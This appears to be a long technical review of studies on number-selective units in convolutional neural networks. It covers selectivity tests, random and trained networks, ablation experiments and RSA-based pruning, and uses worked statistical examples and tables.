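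The researchers got a different result from a third network, which they trained directly on number with 9,600 labelled dot images of the same three kinds. It identified the correct numerosity in 95.6 per cent of new images, and 68.4 per cent of the units in its last convolutional layer were selective. About 60 per cent were still selective when tested with 100 images per combination, so a larger sample does not eliminate selective units in every network. But accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent when the researchers increased the variation in dot size by half, so even this network was insensitive to the display only for images close to those it was trained on.

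NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, also published its reviews. One reviewer agreed that the original result was flawed but objected that both studies treated selective units as the mark of a number sense. The reviewer wrote that such units are "not a necessary condition for number sense" because a network could use a population code instead, and suggested training a linear readout on the layer rather than counting units. The authors accepted that a population code was possible. They disagreed with the 2019 study about how many units pass a test, and even if none did, the layer could still carry usable information about number.

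The same reviewer asked for effect sizes, which measure how strongly numerosity influences a unit rather than whether the influence is detectable. The authors reported eta squared, the share of variation in a unit's responses that numerosity explains. Among selective units, it averaged 0.25 with 5 images per combination and 0.08 with 100.

Most or all of that fall could come from selection. With 5 images per combination, numerosity has to explain about an eighth of a unit's variation to reach significance, so every unit that passes has a large eta squared. With 100, less than 1 per cent is enough, so the average can include weakly influenced units. Chance variation also inflates eta squared in small samples, by about 0.06 here. The lower averages therefore do not show that any particular unit was less tuned than it had seemed. An average for 100 images also requires that at least a few units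 passed, so the reported zero at 80 is presumably rounded, unless the averages come from a different network.

### Number detectors without training

Other researchers considered the same result in random networks a discovery. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, took a trained AlexNet and shuffled the weights of the filters in each convolutional layer. Shuffling keeps the weight values but destroys the pattern the network had learned. By the same statistical criterion, 9.58 per cent of units in the last convolutional layer were number-selective. A classifier trained on those units could compare the numerosities of two images.

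Gwangsu Kim, Jaeson Jang and colleagues published the full study in 2021 as *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, reporting that 8.52 per cent of units were number-selective. A summary from KAIST, their university in South Korea, said the findings suggest that innate abilities can arise from the statistics of a network's feedforward wiring, without learning. In November 2026, Cho and colleagues, using the same criterion, reported that 7.7 per cent of units were selective in an untrained AlexNet and 5.7 per cent in a trained one, though tuning was sharper after training.

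Jang and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. In their account, earlier layers contain units whose responses only rise or only fall with number, and a later unit adds these up with random weights. Such a sum can peak in the middle. Suppose a falling input responds to n dots with 1 − n/30, and a rising input responds with n/(n + 4), which climbs quickly and then levels off. With equal weights, their sum is 1.17 for one dot, 1.40 for seven and 0.88 for thirty. Calculus gives the exact position of the peak:

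preferred numerosity = √(120 × weight of rising input / weight of falling input) − 4

With equal weights, the peak is at about 7. Doubling the weight of the falling input moves it to about 4, and doubling the weight of the rising input moves it to about 11. Random weights would therefore spread preferred numerosities across the range. The example depends on one of the responses levelling off, because two straight lines add up to a straight line, which has its maximum at one end. In a convolutional network, bends can arise because a unit's output cannot fall below zero.

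In simulations, Jang and colleagues obtained units tuned to every numerosity they tested. In the shuffled AlexNet, units tuned to small numbers received strong inputs from falling units, as the account predicts. An earlier paper, *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (2018), reports 23 number-sensitive summation units in an untrained network of another type and 62 after the network had learned to model its input images. That study identified the units by regression rather than analysis of variance.

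The ablation in the 2019 study does not rule out this mechanism, even though tuning survived the loss of summation units. Nasr and colleagues removed only units that passed the full selectivity test and also fitted a straight line. A unit whose response falls with number but also depends on dot size would fail the test and stay in the network, where it could still help to build tuned units in the next layer. Ruling out the mechanism would require removing every unit whose response rises or falls with number, including units that also respond to features such as dot size.

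The random networks undermine one inference from the 2019 study, that selectivity for number results from learning to see objects. They provide little evidence about whether selective units are causally important, because a readout can use information about number in a random network too.

### Why the count falls

Suppose that neither number, display nor their interaction had any effect on any unit, and that the three tests were independent. A unit would then be labelled selective only if its numerosity effect was significant by chance and the other two were not:

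0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0098

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, about 370 units in a layer of 37,632 would pass the test by chance. The reviewer who raised the lack of correction for multiple tests estimated that 1 per cent of the selective units were false positives. But the rate applies to all tested units without an effect, so false positives could make up about a tenth of the 3,601 units listed as selective. They cannot account for most of the list unless the responses badly violate the test's assumptions. Some violation is likely, because many units output zero on most images and their responses vary more in some conditions than in others. The 49 units in a feature map also share a filter, so chance passes will tend to cluster, and the total could be well above or below 370.

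The numerosity test has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent at any sample size. If the detectors had all been false positives, the selective share would have stayed at about 1 per cent as images were added. A share well below that means that nearly all responsive units showed a significant effect of display or an interaction. Brandes and colleagues also found a share below the chance level, 0.05 to 0.39 per cent, with 16,000 naturalistic images.

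Such effects are to be expected in these displays. A single dot is about 14 pixels wide in the standard set but 39 pixels wide in the constant-area set, where it has to fill the total area of 1,200 pixels by itself. With 30 dots, the constant-area dots are about half as wide as the standard ones. Few units in a network trained on photographs are likely to give exactly the same average response to both sets. Zhang and Wu's number-trained network had learned to give the same answer for all three kinds of display, which may be why so many of its units kept passing.

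A small display effect can quickly disqualify a tuned unit. Suppose numerosity explains 10 per cent of the variation in a unit's responses, display explains 1 per cent, and the two do not interact. The table gives the approximate probability of each result.

| Images per combination | Total images | Numerosity effect significant | Display effect significant | Unit labelled selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
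| 7 | 336 | 96% | 18% | 78% |
| 20 | 960 | over 99% | 66% | 34% |
| 80 | 3,840 | over 99% | over 99% | under 1% |

The unit is identical in every row, and number influences it ten times as much as display does. It usually passes with 336 images, because the test is too weak to detect the display effect, but almost never passes with 3,840. The test treats a display effect that isn't significant as no effect at all, so the result depends on how many images are used.

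This explains how the count could reach zero even if some units were tuned to number. It doesn't show that the original list was right, because units with display effects much larger than 1 per cent can also pass when the sample is small. Zhang and Wu's result is good evidence that hardly any units in the object-trained network respond to number without being affected at all by the display, but much weaker evidence that number has no consistent influence on them.

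Correcting for multiple tests would not solve the problem. A stricter threshold for numerosity would exclude most units that pass by chance, but the same threshold for display and interaction would make those effects harder to detect, so more units would pass. A criterion based on effect sizes would be more stable. For example, it could require numerosity to explain at least 5 per cent of a unit's variation, and display and interaction together to explain less than 1 per cent. Adding images would then make the estimates more precise without steadily reducing the number of units that qualify.

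### The consequences for ablation

Which units an experimenter would remove as number detectors depends on the test and the number of images used to identify them. In the object-trained network, about 3,600 units would qualify with 7 images per combination, about 750 with 20, and almost none with 80. Ablating the 750 would leave thousands of units that qualified with 7 images, and a refitted readout could use all of them. If performance barely changed, that might be because the test was strict rather than because number tuning is unimportant.

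But a long list includes units that passed by chance, which make the group look less important than its truly tuned members are. Retesting on a second, independent set of images would remove most of them. About four of the roughly 370 units that passed by chance would be expected to pass again, whereas the unit in the table would pass the second test 78 per cent of the time.

Every version of the test also excludes units that respond to both number and display. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (2023), a study of a brain-inspired network trained on number, analyses these "conjunctive" neurons alongside the selective ones. In the layer that models a number-related part of the parietal cortex, the selective neurons had much the same tuning precision and stability as number-sensitive neurons overall. A readout can combine conjunctive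 units to cancel the display's influence, as it did with units A and B in the earlier toy example, so conjunctive units are obvious candidates to take over when an experimenter removes the selective ones.

An experimenter can check how much these choices matter by repeating the ablation with several lists of units, from strict to lenient, and comparing each with random groups of the same size. When Nasr and Nieder silenced tuned units in 2021, they used a single list, the 3,939 units that passed the original test on displays of zero to four dots.

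## Two experiments that silenced number-tuned units

About a fifth of those 3,939 units, or roughly 790, responded most strongly to displays with no items. Nasr and Nieder silenced them to see whether a readout could still recognise an empty display, and then silenced the units tuned to one, two, three and four dots. Silencing tuned units caused specific errors. In 2023 a group at Stanford University ran a different kind of ablation on a network it had trained to report how many dots an image contains. That network did just as well without the tuned units that the researchers removed.

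### Units tuned to zero

An empty display was a dark background. To vary the network's responses to it, Nasr and Nieder multiplied the output of every convolutional unit by a random number with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. This noise barely affected object naming.

They used 600 images, 40 for each combination of numerosity and display. Zhang and Wu found that only about 2 per cent of units passed the selectivity test with 20 images per combination, yet here 10.5 per cent passed with twice as many. The displays may explain the difference. An empty display is the same picture in all three kinds of display, so a unit's response to it cannot depend on the kind. A single dot was also about the same size in the standard and constant-area displays (36 and 39 pixels wide), unlike in 2019. The added noise would make small differences between responses to the displays harder to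 detect.

On average, the zero-tuned units responded more to one dot than to two, and more to two than to three. Nasr and Nieder regard this as a distance effect and conclude that the network represents zero as the smallest number, next to one. Monkeys, crows and honeybees similarly confuse an empty display with one item more often than with two.

A unit that prefers zero and responds less and less to larger numbers can be described more simply as a summation unit whose response only falls, since no numerosity lies below zero. It might be active by default, with each additional dot suppressing it a little more. The control displays cannot fully separate number from other features here, because the constant-area displays contain 1,200 pixels of dots whether they show one dot or four, but an empty display contains none.

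### Silencing one numerosity at a time

Nasr and Nieder reported 80 per cent accuracy for matching two images, and 96.6 per cent when the trial involved an empty display. For the silencing experiment they trained a second readout to classify a single image by the number of dots it contained, from zero to four. This readout was a support vector machine, a classifier that fits the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Five numerosities make ten pairs, so the readout learned ten boundaries and combined their results into one answer. Like the matching readout, it received input only from the selective units.

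This readout was right 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. It was trained and tested on images from trials that the matching readout had got right, so the figure probably overstates its accuracy on unselected images. Its accuracy was significantly lower on images from trials that the matching readout had got wrong. Nasr and Nieder cite this drop as evidence that the tuned units are relevant to behaviour. But both readouts used the same units, so an image that was hard for one was likely to be hard for the other.

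Nasr and Nieder silenced all the units tuned to numerosity zero by setting their outputs to 0 while testing the trained classifier, which they did not retrain (a zero ablation with a fixed readout). As a control, they silenced an equal number of randomly chosen units tuned to other numerosities. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times, with new images and newly trained classifiers.

Without the zero-tuned units, the readout recognised significantly fewer empty displays (p < 0.0001). Silencing the control units did not affect its recognition of empty displays but made it worse at classifying displays that contained dots. Silencing all the units tuned to any other numerosity significantly impaired classification of that numerosity. The p-value reflects how consistent the loss was rather than how large, since a drop of one percentage point would be just as significant if it occurred in nearly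 all of the 50 repetitions.

The control makes this stronger evidence than the 2019 ablation of summation units, which had none.

### Why the errors were so specific

A fixed readout can produce this result even when other units could replace each group of tuned units. Suppose a layer has five groups of units, one for each numerosity from zero to four. Each group responds with 1 to its preferred numerosity, and with 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to numerosities one, two, three and four steps away. An empty display then produces the pattern (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0), and a single dot produces (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1). The readout stores all five patterns and chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the activity it receives.

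Silencing the zero-tuned group changes the pattern for an empty display to (0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0). The new pattern is a distance of 1 from the stored pattern for zero but only 0.61 from the pattern for one dot, so the readout outputs "one". Similarly, silencing any other group makes the readout get that group's preferred numerosity wrong and every other numerosity right, including zero.

Yet the four remaining groups still produce a different pattern for each of the five numerosities, so a readout refitted to them would make no errors in this noise-free example. Some information has been lost, though. The distance between the patterns for zero and one has fallen from 0.61 to 0.36, so with noise the readout would confuse the two more often than before.

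Part of the damage comes from setting the silenced units' activity to zero. With each silenced group set to its average activity instead, the readout classifies one, two and three dots correctly again. It still mistakes zero for one and four for three, but only narrowly, with a distance of 0.38 from the wrong pattern and 0.41 from the right one.

Silencing zero-tuned units creates a particularly direct false signal. These units are most active when a display is empty, so an output of zero resembles their response to several dots. Cho and colleagues avoid this in their own ablations by removing only the activity's deviation from its average.

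The control units, which are tuned to one or more dots, respond less to an empty display than to their preferred numerosity, and some may hardly respond to it at all. Setting their output to zero therefore changes relatively little on empty displays, the images that matter for this comparison. A closer control would silence units that failed the selectivity test but are just as active on empty displays as the zero-tuned units.

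The readout had no access to such units, because Nasr and Nieder excluded the other 33,693 units in the layer before training it. Many of these units may respond to dots, so their inactivity could also indicate an empty display. A blank picture is so unlike the others that a readout with access to the whole layer would probably recognise it without any zero-tuned units. The paper reports neither a readout with that access nor one refitted after the silencing.

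Nasr and Nieder conclude that zero-tuned units are functionally relevant to the network's discrimination performance, but their experiment supports only a narrower claim about the classifier. Trained on selective units alone, the classifier relied on each group's activity to identify that group's preferred numerosity. With its weights fixed, it could not compensate for the loss of a group. This shows more than selectivity, but it cannot show that the object-recognition network relies on these units, because the classifier, not that network, produced the number judgements.

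### A network trained to report number

A network with its own output for number allows a more direct test. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Percy Mistry, Anthony Strock and colleagues adapted an object-recognition network called CORnet-S. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues had designed CORnet-S as a compact model of the brain regions primates use to recognise objects (*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, 2019). It has four convolutional areas, named after the brain regions V1, V2, V4 and IT. The last three are recurrent, meaning each processes its own output again, for two or four passes in total, before sending the result on.

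Mistry and colleagues started from a version of the model that had already learned to name objects in photographs. They called its four areas V1, V2, V3 and IPS because they meant the model to represent a different pathway in the brain. IPS stands for the intraparietal sulcus, a part of the parietal cortex, but before the training on number, this layer was the last stage of an object recogniser. The four areas have about 200,000, 100,000, 50,000 and 25,000 units, respectively.

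The researchers trained the network to classify images by how many dots they contained, from one to nine. They used 36,000 images in eight kinds of display, which varied the size of the dots, their total area and the area over which they spread. Accuracy on 7,200 new images was 13.1 per cent before this training (chance was 11 per cent). It rose to 77.0 per cent after one epoch, or pass through the training images, 97.5 per cent after five and 99.6 per cent after 50.

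Mistry and colleagues point out that the network contained number-sensitive units before this training but could not yet identify numbers. But the initial score is weak evidence about those units, because the output had not yet learned to use them. Refitting the readout could have measured how much information about number was already present.

### How training reorganised the number units

The study calls units that were sensitive to number before the number training "spontaneous number neurons". A unit counts as number-sensitive if its average response differs significantly between numerosities, and as selective if, in addition, the kind of display has no significant effect. As described, this test of selectivity is looser than the one from 2019 because it does not include interactions between number and display.

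Before training, 97 per cent of units in the IPS layer were sensitive to number, but 6 per cent were selective for it. Most of the units that carried some information about number therefore also responded to other features of the display.

The table shows what happened to the units that were selective before training. The last column gives the share that kept their preferred numerosity, among those still selective after training.

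| Layer | Kept preference | Switched preference | Lost selectivity | Kept preference, among those still selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 14.5% | 19% | 66% | 43% |
| V2 | 17.2% | 27% | 56% | 39% |
| V3 | 6.1% | 23% | 71% | 21% |
| IPS | 2.9% | 17% | 80% | 15% |

If training had assigned new preferences at random, with all nine numerosities equally common, about 11 per cent of the units that stayed selective would have kept their old preference. This chance level would be higher if some preferences were more common than others. The IPS figure of 15 per cent is not far above 11 per cent. In the broader group of number-sensitive units in the IPS layer, almost all remained sensitive to number, but only 13.6 per cent kept their preference. Many of the "persistent" units in that layer may therefore have changed during training and ended up with the same preference by coincidence. In V1 and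 V2, retention is well above the chance level.

Training also improved the tuning of selective units in the IPS layer. The researchers measured selectivity by comparing each unit's responses to individual images and counting how often its preferred numerosity produced the stronger response. The average rose from 33 to 73 per cent. They also measured how closely the ranking of a unit's responses to the nine numerosities agreed across all eight kinds of display, where 1 is perfect agreement. This rose from 0.34 to 0.91. Both measures changed much less in the earlier layers.

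Nieder (2025), in *Neuronal mechanisms enhancing selectivity of the innate number sense via learning*, reports a different pattern in neural recordings from two monkeys before and after they learned to discriminate numbers of dots. Number neurons in the prefrontal cortex became slightly more common and more sharply tuned. Tuning did not sharpen in the intraparietal sulcus, the region that the network's last layer is named after. The comparison is imperfect because the monkey data describe the same brain areas at two times, whereas Mistry and colleagues followed individual units. Still, the recordings are a reason not to assume that spontaneous number neurons in animals are as easily disrupted as those in the network.

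### Ablating the persistent units

Mistry and colleagues called a spontaneous unit persistent if it was still number-sensitive at a given epoch and had the same preferred numerosity as before training. At each epoch they identified the persistent units in the IPS layer and cut their connections to the output, which has the same effect as setting their activity to zero. They then did the reverse, cutting off every unit in the layer except the persistent ones. They kept the output's weights fixed during both tests.

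Removing the persistent units did not noticeably reduce accuracy at any stage, and it still levelled off at 99.7 per cent. With only the persistent units connected, accuracy was 25 per cent. The researchers conclude that these units are not critical for classifying numerosity, and that they gradually become less important as training continues.

The first result is clear evidence that the trained output does not need the persistent units. A ceiling effect cannot fully explain it, because removing the units did no visible harm even in the early epochs, when the intact network was still making many errors. But how far the result generalizes to number-tuned units depends on how many units the researchers removed. Under the strict definition, the persistent units made up 0.2 per cent of the IPS layer after training, or about 50 of its 25,000 units. Under the broader definition, they made up about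 13 per cent, or 3,300 units. The researchers ran the ablation under each definition and found no loss either time, though they report only one pair of final accuracies.

Losing 50 units from a layer of 25,000 should rarely matter, whatever their tuning. It would matter even less if the number network's output layer, like that of CORnet-S, uses the average of each feature map over all its positions. A single unit would then contribute only one forty-ninth of an average, and losing 50 scattered units would barely change any of the roughly 500 averages. The lack of any effect from removing 3,300 units is more informative. However, Mistry and colleagues do not report removing the same number of random units, so it is unclear whether the persistent units mattered less than others or whether the layer could lose any 13 per cent of its units.

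The 25 per cent accuracy is harder to interpret. It shows that the persistent units alone are not enough for the original readout, but a readout trained only on them might do much better. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, if 45 of the 90 weak units are kept and everything else is set to zero, the original readout scores about 50 per cent, or chance, because its total almost never reaches the threshold. A readout refitted to those 45 units would be right 84 per cent of the time.

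The significance of the 25 per cent accuracy also depends on how many units produced it. If it came from about 50 units, then 0.2 per cent of the layer was enough to more than double chance accuracy, even though the output had been trained to use thousands of others. If it came from 3,300 units, the result is much less impressive.

Mistry and colleagues also compared the persistent units with units that had become number-sensitive or switched preference during training. They used a form of RSA that measures the distance between a group's average activity patterns for each pair of numerosities. The patterns were much less distinct in the persistent group. This agrees with the ablation result, but group size may explain part of the difference. The distance sums differences across units, so it tends to grow with the number of units. Under the strict definition, V1 had about 8,000 persistent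 units and IPS had about 50. The researchers scaled the distances by the largest value in any layer, which does not correct for group size.

### Necessary for the answer or for learning it

At each epoch, the researchers identified the persistent units, removed them and measured accuracy. This tests whether the network needs those units to answer at that point in training, but not whether it needed them to learn. To find out whether spontaneous units help with learning, the researchers would have had to remove them before the number training and then train the network without them.

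Accounts of the study sometimes merge these two questions. Stanford HAI's *Neural Networks Help Us Understand How the Brain Recognizes Numbers* (2023) reports that removing the units during learning had no effect on final performance, and that spontaneous number neurons "didn't help with learning at all". The paper concludes that they "do not form an essential foundation for numerical cognition". Both statements go further than the ablation supports. A unit that switched its preference from three to five would not count as persistent, so the ablation would leave it in place, even if its original tuning had given training a useful starting point.

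A later paper from the same laboratory, *Personalized deep neural networks reveal mechanisms of math learning disabilities in children* (Strock, Mistry and Menon, 2025), provides limited evidence on learning. It trained networks based on CORnet-S to solve handwritten addition and subtraction problems, without first training them on objects, and all of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. The task therefore does not require number units produced by learning to recognise objects. But it uses written digits instead of dots, and the networks may have had number-selective units from the start, since untrained networks can contain them.

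The epoch-by-epoch design also makes it harder to conclude that the persistent units became less important, because each epoch's ablation removed a different set of units. At a typical epoch, more than half of the selective units in each layer were transient, meaning that they neither had kept a preference from before training nor would keep their current one to the end. Before the first epoch, every spontaneous unit counts as persistent, but accuracy was only 13.1 per cent, so ablation could barely lower it. The later trend could mean that the output relied less on the same units, or that different units met the definition of persistent.

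### Comparing the two designs

| | 2021 experiment | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | A classifier added by the researchers | The network's own output |
| Inputs available to it | 3,939 selective units | The whole IPS layer, about 25,000 units |
| When the researchers chose the units | Once, before training the classifier | Before the number training and again at each epoch |
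| Units removed | All those tuned to one numerosity | Those that had kept their original preference, whatever it was |
| Share of inputs removed | About 20% for zero | About 0.2% or 13%, depending on the definition |
| Random control | Equal number of other tuned units | None reported |
| Result | Errors at the units' preferred numerosity | No perceptible loss |

The two results are compatible. Nasr and Nieder used a readout that received only number-tuned inputs, and they removed every input tuned to a given numerosity. Mistry and colleagues removed units with many different preferences but left most of the layer intact, including other units tuned to each numerosity. With so many units left, the output could easily tolerate the loss even if it relied on number-tuned units as a class.

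The 2023 network is better for studying causal importance because an ablation can change its own output on number tasks. But it was explicitly trained on number, so the results may not apply to networks trained only on objects, where the debate over number detectors began.

Choosing units by persistence may also have favoured unimportant ones. Training changes a unit according to how much the change reduces the network's errors, which depends partly on how strongly the unit influences the output. A unit with little influence may therefore keep its old tuning. Other units may persist because they were already useful, and only a comparison with matched units could show which explanation is right.

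The ablation does not test the localist view, that a group of number-selective neurons maintains the representation of number, although Mistry and colleagues describe their findings as "strong evidence against" it. About 14 per cent of the initially unselective units in the IPS layer became selective during training, which implies roughly 3,600 selective units in total at the end. Under the strict definition, removing the persistent units removed only about 50 of these. The reverse ablation removed nearly all the other selective units, but it also removed the unselective ones, so it cannot show which group the output depended on.

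Other evidence in the paper suggests that units outside the strictly selective group matter. During the first ten epochs, accuracy rose along with the proportion of number-sensitive units that were new or had switched preference (r = 0.80). There was no correlation when the researchers counted only selective units. This evidence is weak because it comes from only ten data points in a single period of learning, and any two quantities that rise during training tend to correlate. A direct test would compare the loss in accuracy from removing all 3,600 or so selective units from the trained network with the loss from removing equally large random groups of the other units.

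## The pruning test that found number detectors not critical

Both silencing experiments measured how often a readout or a network gave the right number. In *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Truong, Noei and Karami (2024) instead used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to measure how well a layer's activity reflects the differences between numerosities, and pruning to find the units that reflect them best. In many layers, these units included few or no number detectors. The researchers concluded that number detectors are "not critical for population-level representations of numerosity".

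### A mismatch between network and brain

The study followed from an earlier comparison of a network with the human brain. In *The representation of numerosity in the human brain and machines*, Karami (2024) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to record brain activity in 31 people as they viewed arrays of dots. Karami then showed the same kinds of array to CORnet-Z, a simpler relative of CORnet-S with a single convolution in each of its four areas.

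Karami made an RSA table of dissimilarities for each brain region and each network layer. Differences in number helped to explain the tables of many brain regions, from early visual areas to the parietal cortex, even after Karami had accounted for features such as dot size and density. Once Karami also accounted for the table from CORnet-Z's last layer, number explained nothing further in early visual areas, but it still helped to explain the tables of association areas, which combine information at later stages of processing. The last layer therefore captured number roughly as early visual areas represent it, but did not fully capture how association areas represent it.

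Training made little difference to this result. Karami retrained one version of the network to sort everyday photographs by how many prominent objects they showed (zero, one, two, three, or at least four). The retrained network reached 65 per cent accuracy, but its layers were no more like the brain than before.

Standard RSA might have hidden a closer resemblance to association areas because it weights all units equally, although units whose activity varies more still have more influence. If a few units represented number as association areas do, thousands of irrelevant units could obscure the similarity. Number detectors were obvious candidates for such a group, and pruning was a way to look for it.

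### How pruning works with RSA

Truong and colleagues adapted their procedure from Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues (2023), in *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*. That study tried to predict people's ratings of how similar two photographs were from 4,096 units near the end of VGG-19, an object-recognition network. It worked as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of images from the activity of all the units, and score how well the resulting table matches the human ratings.
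2. Remove one unit, recompute the table and the score, and put the unit back. The drop in the score is the unit's importance. Repeat for every unit.
3. Starting from an empty set, add the units one by one from most to least important, and recompute the score each time.
4. Keep the set that had the highest score.
5. Test this set on images that played no part in choosing it.

Tarigopula and colleagues used six collections of 120 photographs each. In each collection, they chose units using 96 images and tested them on the other 24, then repeated this with different splits so that each image served once as a test image. Pruning improved the predictions for new images in all six collections and beat three alternative methods in 17 of 18 comparisons.

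Reweighting, an alternative to pruning, multiplies each unit's contribution by a learned weight. It also improves the match with human ratings, but it reduced VGG-19's accuracy at naming objects from 72.7 to 9.4 per cent, while pruning preserved much more of that accuracy.

Some pruning methods don't need human ratings to choose which units to remove. Truong and Hasson (2022), in *Using deep neural networks for modeling representational spaces*, removed most of the units that were inactive for a majority of images, and the match with human ratings stayed the same or improved.

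### An example with three units

Suppose a layer has three units, and an experimenter shows the network images of 4, 8 and 16 dots in turn. Unit A responds with 1, 2 and 3. Unit B responds with 0, 0 and 1. Unit C responds with 0, 2 and 0, so it is tuned to 8.

On a logarithmic scale, 4 and 8 dots are one doubling apart, as are 8 and 16, while 4 and 16 are two doublings apart, so the target table is 1, 1 and 2. For simplicity, the dissimilarity of two displays here is the sum of the absolute differences between the units' responses, rather than one minus a correlation.

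| Units | 4 and 8 dots | 8 and 16 dots | 4 and 16 dots | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 | 4 | 3 | −0.50 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.87 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1.00 |
| B and C | 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.87 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Dropping C raises the score from −0.50 to 0.87. Dropping A lowers it, and dropping B lowers it slightly more, so the ranking is B, A, C. Adding the units back in that order gives scores of 0.50, 0.87 and −0.50, so the procedure keeps A and B.

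Yet C is an ideal number detector, since it responds only to 8 dots. Pruning discards it because it responds identically to 4 and 16 dots, the two displays that should be furthest apart under the target. If other units preferred 4 and 16, and their responses tapered off gradually, the combined table would put those two displays furthest apart. So whether pruning keeps a tuned unit depends on which other units are in the layer.

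The procedure also misses the best set, A alone, because it ranks each unit by the effect of removing it from the full layer and does not revise the ranking as the set changes. Methods that revise the ranking are much slower, which matters in a layer of 262,144 units.

### Twenty-four layers, 32 kinds of display

Truong's thesis reprints the 2024 paper with its methods and results. The researchers tested CORnet-Z and CORnet-S, each in three versions. One had random weights, another was trained to name objects in photographs, and the third was trained first on objects and then to distinguish ten numerosities between 6 and 29. Each network had four layers, which made 24 cases.

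The test displays varied in the number of dots (6, 10, 17 or 29), the average dot size (four values) and the area over which the dots spread (two values). For each of the 32 combinations, the researchers averaged the activity over 100 images. They then compared the layer's table with the theoretical table, which is based on the logarithms of the numerosities. The theoretical table contains no human judgements, although the researchers describe it as reflecting human behaviour.

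Each numerosity is about 1.7 times the one before, so the 496 pairs of displays fall into only four groups in the target table. The two displays have the same number of dots in 112 pairs, and are one step apart in 192 pairs, two steps in 128 and three steps in 64.

To find number detectors, Truong and colleagues extended the 2019 test to three factors (number, dot size and spread), so an effect of dot size, spread or any of the four interactions could disqualify a unit. With 3,200 images, this test is very strict, and at most 0.39 per cent of the units in any layer passed.

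Under the same assumptions as for the 2019 test, 0.94 per cent of units would pass by chance (0.01 × 0.99⁶). Every list of detectors contained a smaller share of units than that, so most units evidently failed because something other than number affected them, and many of the few that passed may have done so by chance.

The last layer of the number-trained CORnet-S had no number detectors. Mistry and colleagues used a looser test, and their figures imply about 3,600 selective units in the last layer of a CORnet-S that had also learned number. The two studies' conclusions about "number detectors" therefore concern very different groups of units.

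### Overlap with the pruned sets

Truong and colleagues measured overlap as the number of units both methods selected, divided by the size of the smaller set. A score of 1 means the larger set contains all of the smaller one. If the two methods chose units independently, the expected score would be the larger set's share of the layer. The paper does not report this chance level. The last column of the table gives it for the networks trained only on photographs.

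| Network and layer | Units kept by pruning | Number detectors | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-Z, V1 | 101,511 (39%) | 68 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| CORnet-Z, V2 | 45,421 (35%) | 44 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| CORnet-Z, V4 | 32,264 (49%) | 13 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| CORnet-Z, IT | 6,074 (19%) | 32 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| CORnet-S, V1 | 58,310 (22%) | 803 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| CORnet-S, V2 | 6,886 (5%) | 414 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
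| CORnet-S, V4 | 423 (0.6%) | 101 | 0 | 0.01 |
| CORnet-S, IT | 66 (0.2%) | 126 | 0 | less than 0.01 |

The researchers conclude that the two methods generally select different units. But of the 23 overlap scores across all three versions of both networks, nine are above chance, one is about equal to chance and 13 are below it.

Eight of the scores are zero, but five of these are uninformative because random selection would have produced fewer than two shared units on average. The other three are for the first layer of the untrained CORnet-Z and the V4 layers of the untrained and number-trained CORnet-S. Random selection would have produced between 10 and 21 shared units on average in these layers, so pruning does seem to have passed over number detectors there.

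In some cases, pruning kept number detectors at a higher rate than other units. In the V4 layer of the photograph-trained CORnet-Z, it kept all 13 detectors and about half of the other units. If selectivity had no bearing on which units were kept, the chance of keeping all 13 would have been about 1 in 10,000. The real chance is probably higher, because units that share a filter tend to behave alike. Even so, the result in this layer does not support the idea that the best-matching units exclude number detectors.

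### How well each group matched the target

The retained units matched the target better than the full layer did. Without a test on new displays, this is weak evidence, because the procedure could not have produced a worse match. Its last step restores the full layer by adding back the final unit, so the highest score across all steps can't be lower than the full layer's.

Tarigopula and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on held-out images. Truong and colleagues describe no such test. They chose among tens or hundreds of thousands of units to match a table with only four distinct levels, so some units could have improved the match by luck. New images of the same 32 kinds of display would be a fairly easy test, since averaging 100 images already removes most of the variation due to dot position. A harder test would be to choose the units using three of the dot sizes and compute the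 score on the fourth.

The researchers also computed a score from the number detectors alone. This was possible in 22 cases, since one layer had no detectors and another had only one. The detectors did worse than the pruned set in 20 of those cases. This is unsurprising because the pruning procedure selected units based on this score, while the analysis of variance did not.

The two exceptions were the V1 and V2 layers of the number-trained CORnet-S. In V1, 939 number detectors matched the target at least as well as a pruned set of 117,169 units. In V2, 121 number detectors matched it at least as well as a pruned set of 39,881. As in the three-unit example, pruning had not found the only good set, and a different selection rule produced a much smaller one.

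In eight of the 22 cases, the detectors also did worse than the full layer, which Truong and colleagues cite as evidence that the detectors are unimportant. But in the other 14 cases, the detectors did at least as well as the full layer while making up less than 0.4 per cent of it. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that detectors carry no useful information about number.

Those 14 cases also need a test on new images, because the researchers identified the detectors from responses to the same displays they used to compute the scores. A unit that passed by chance would have average responses that happened to differ between numerosities in those images, and that difference alone could produce some match with the target.

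### Pruning and ablation answer different questions

Because pruning searches for a sufficient set of units, it does not measure what is lost without some other set. Let R(U) be the RSA score of a set of units U, let P be the pruned set and let D be the number detectors. If P contains no units from D, then D is not necessary for reaching R(P). To find out what D contributes to the layer, an experimenter needs a different quantity:

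loss from ablation = R(all units) − R(all units except D)

The three-unit example shows how pruning and ablation can disagree. Unit B alone scores 0.50, higher than the full layer's −0.50, so by the 2024 paper's reasoning, unit A would not be critical, since the match can improve without it. But removing A from the full layer lowers the score to −0.87, and A alone matches the target perfectly.

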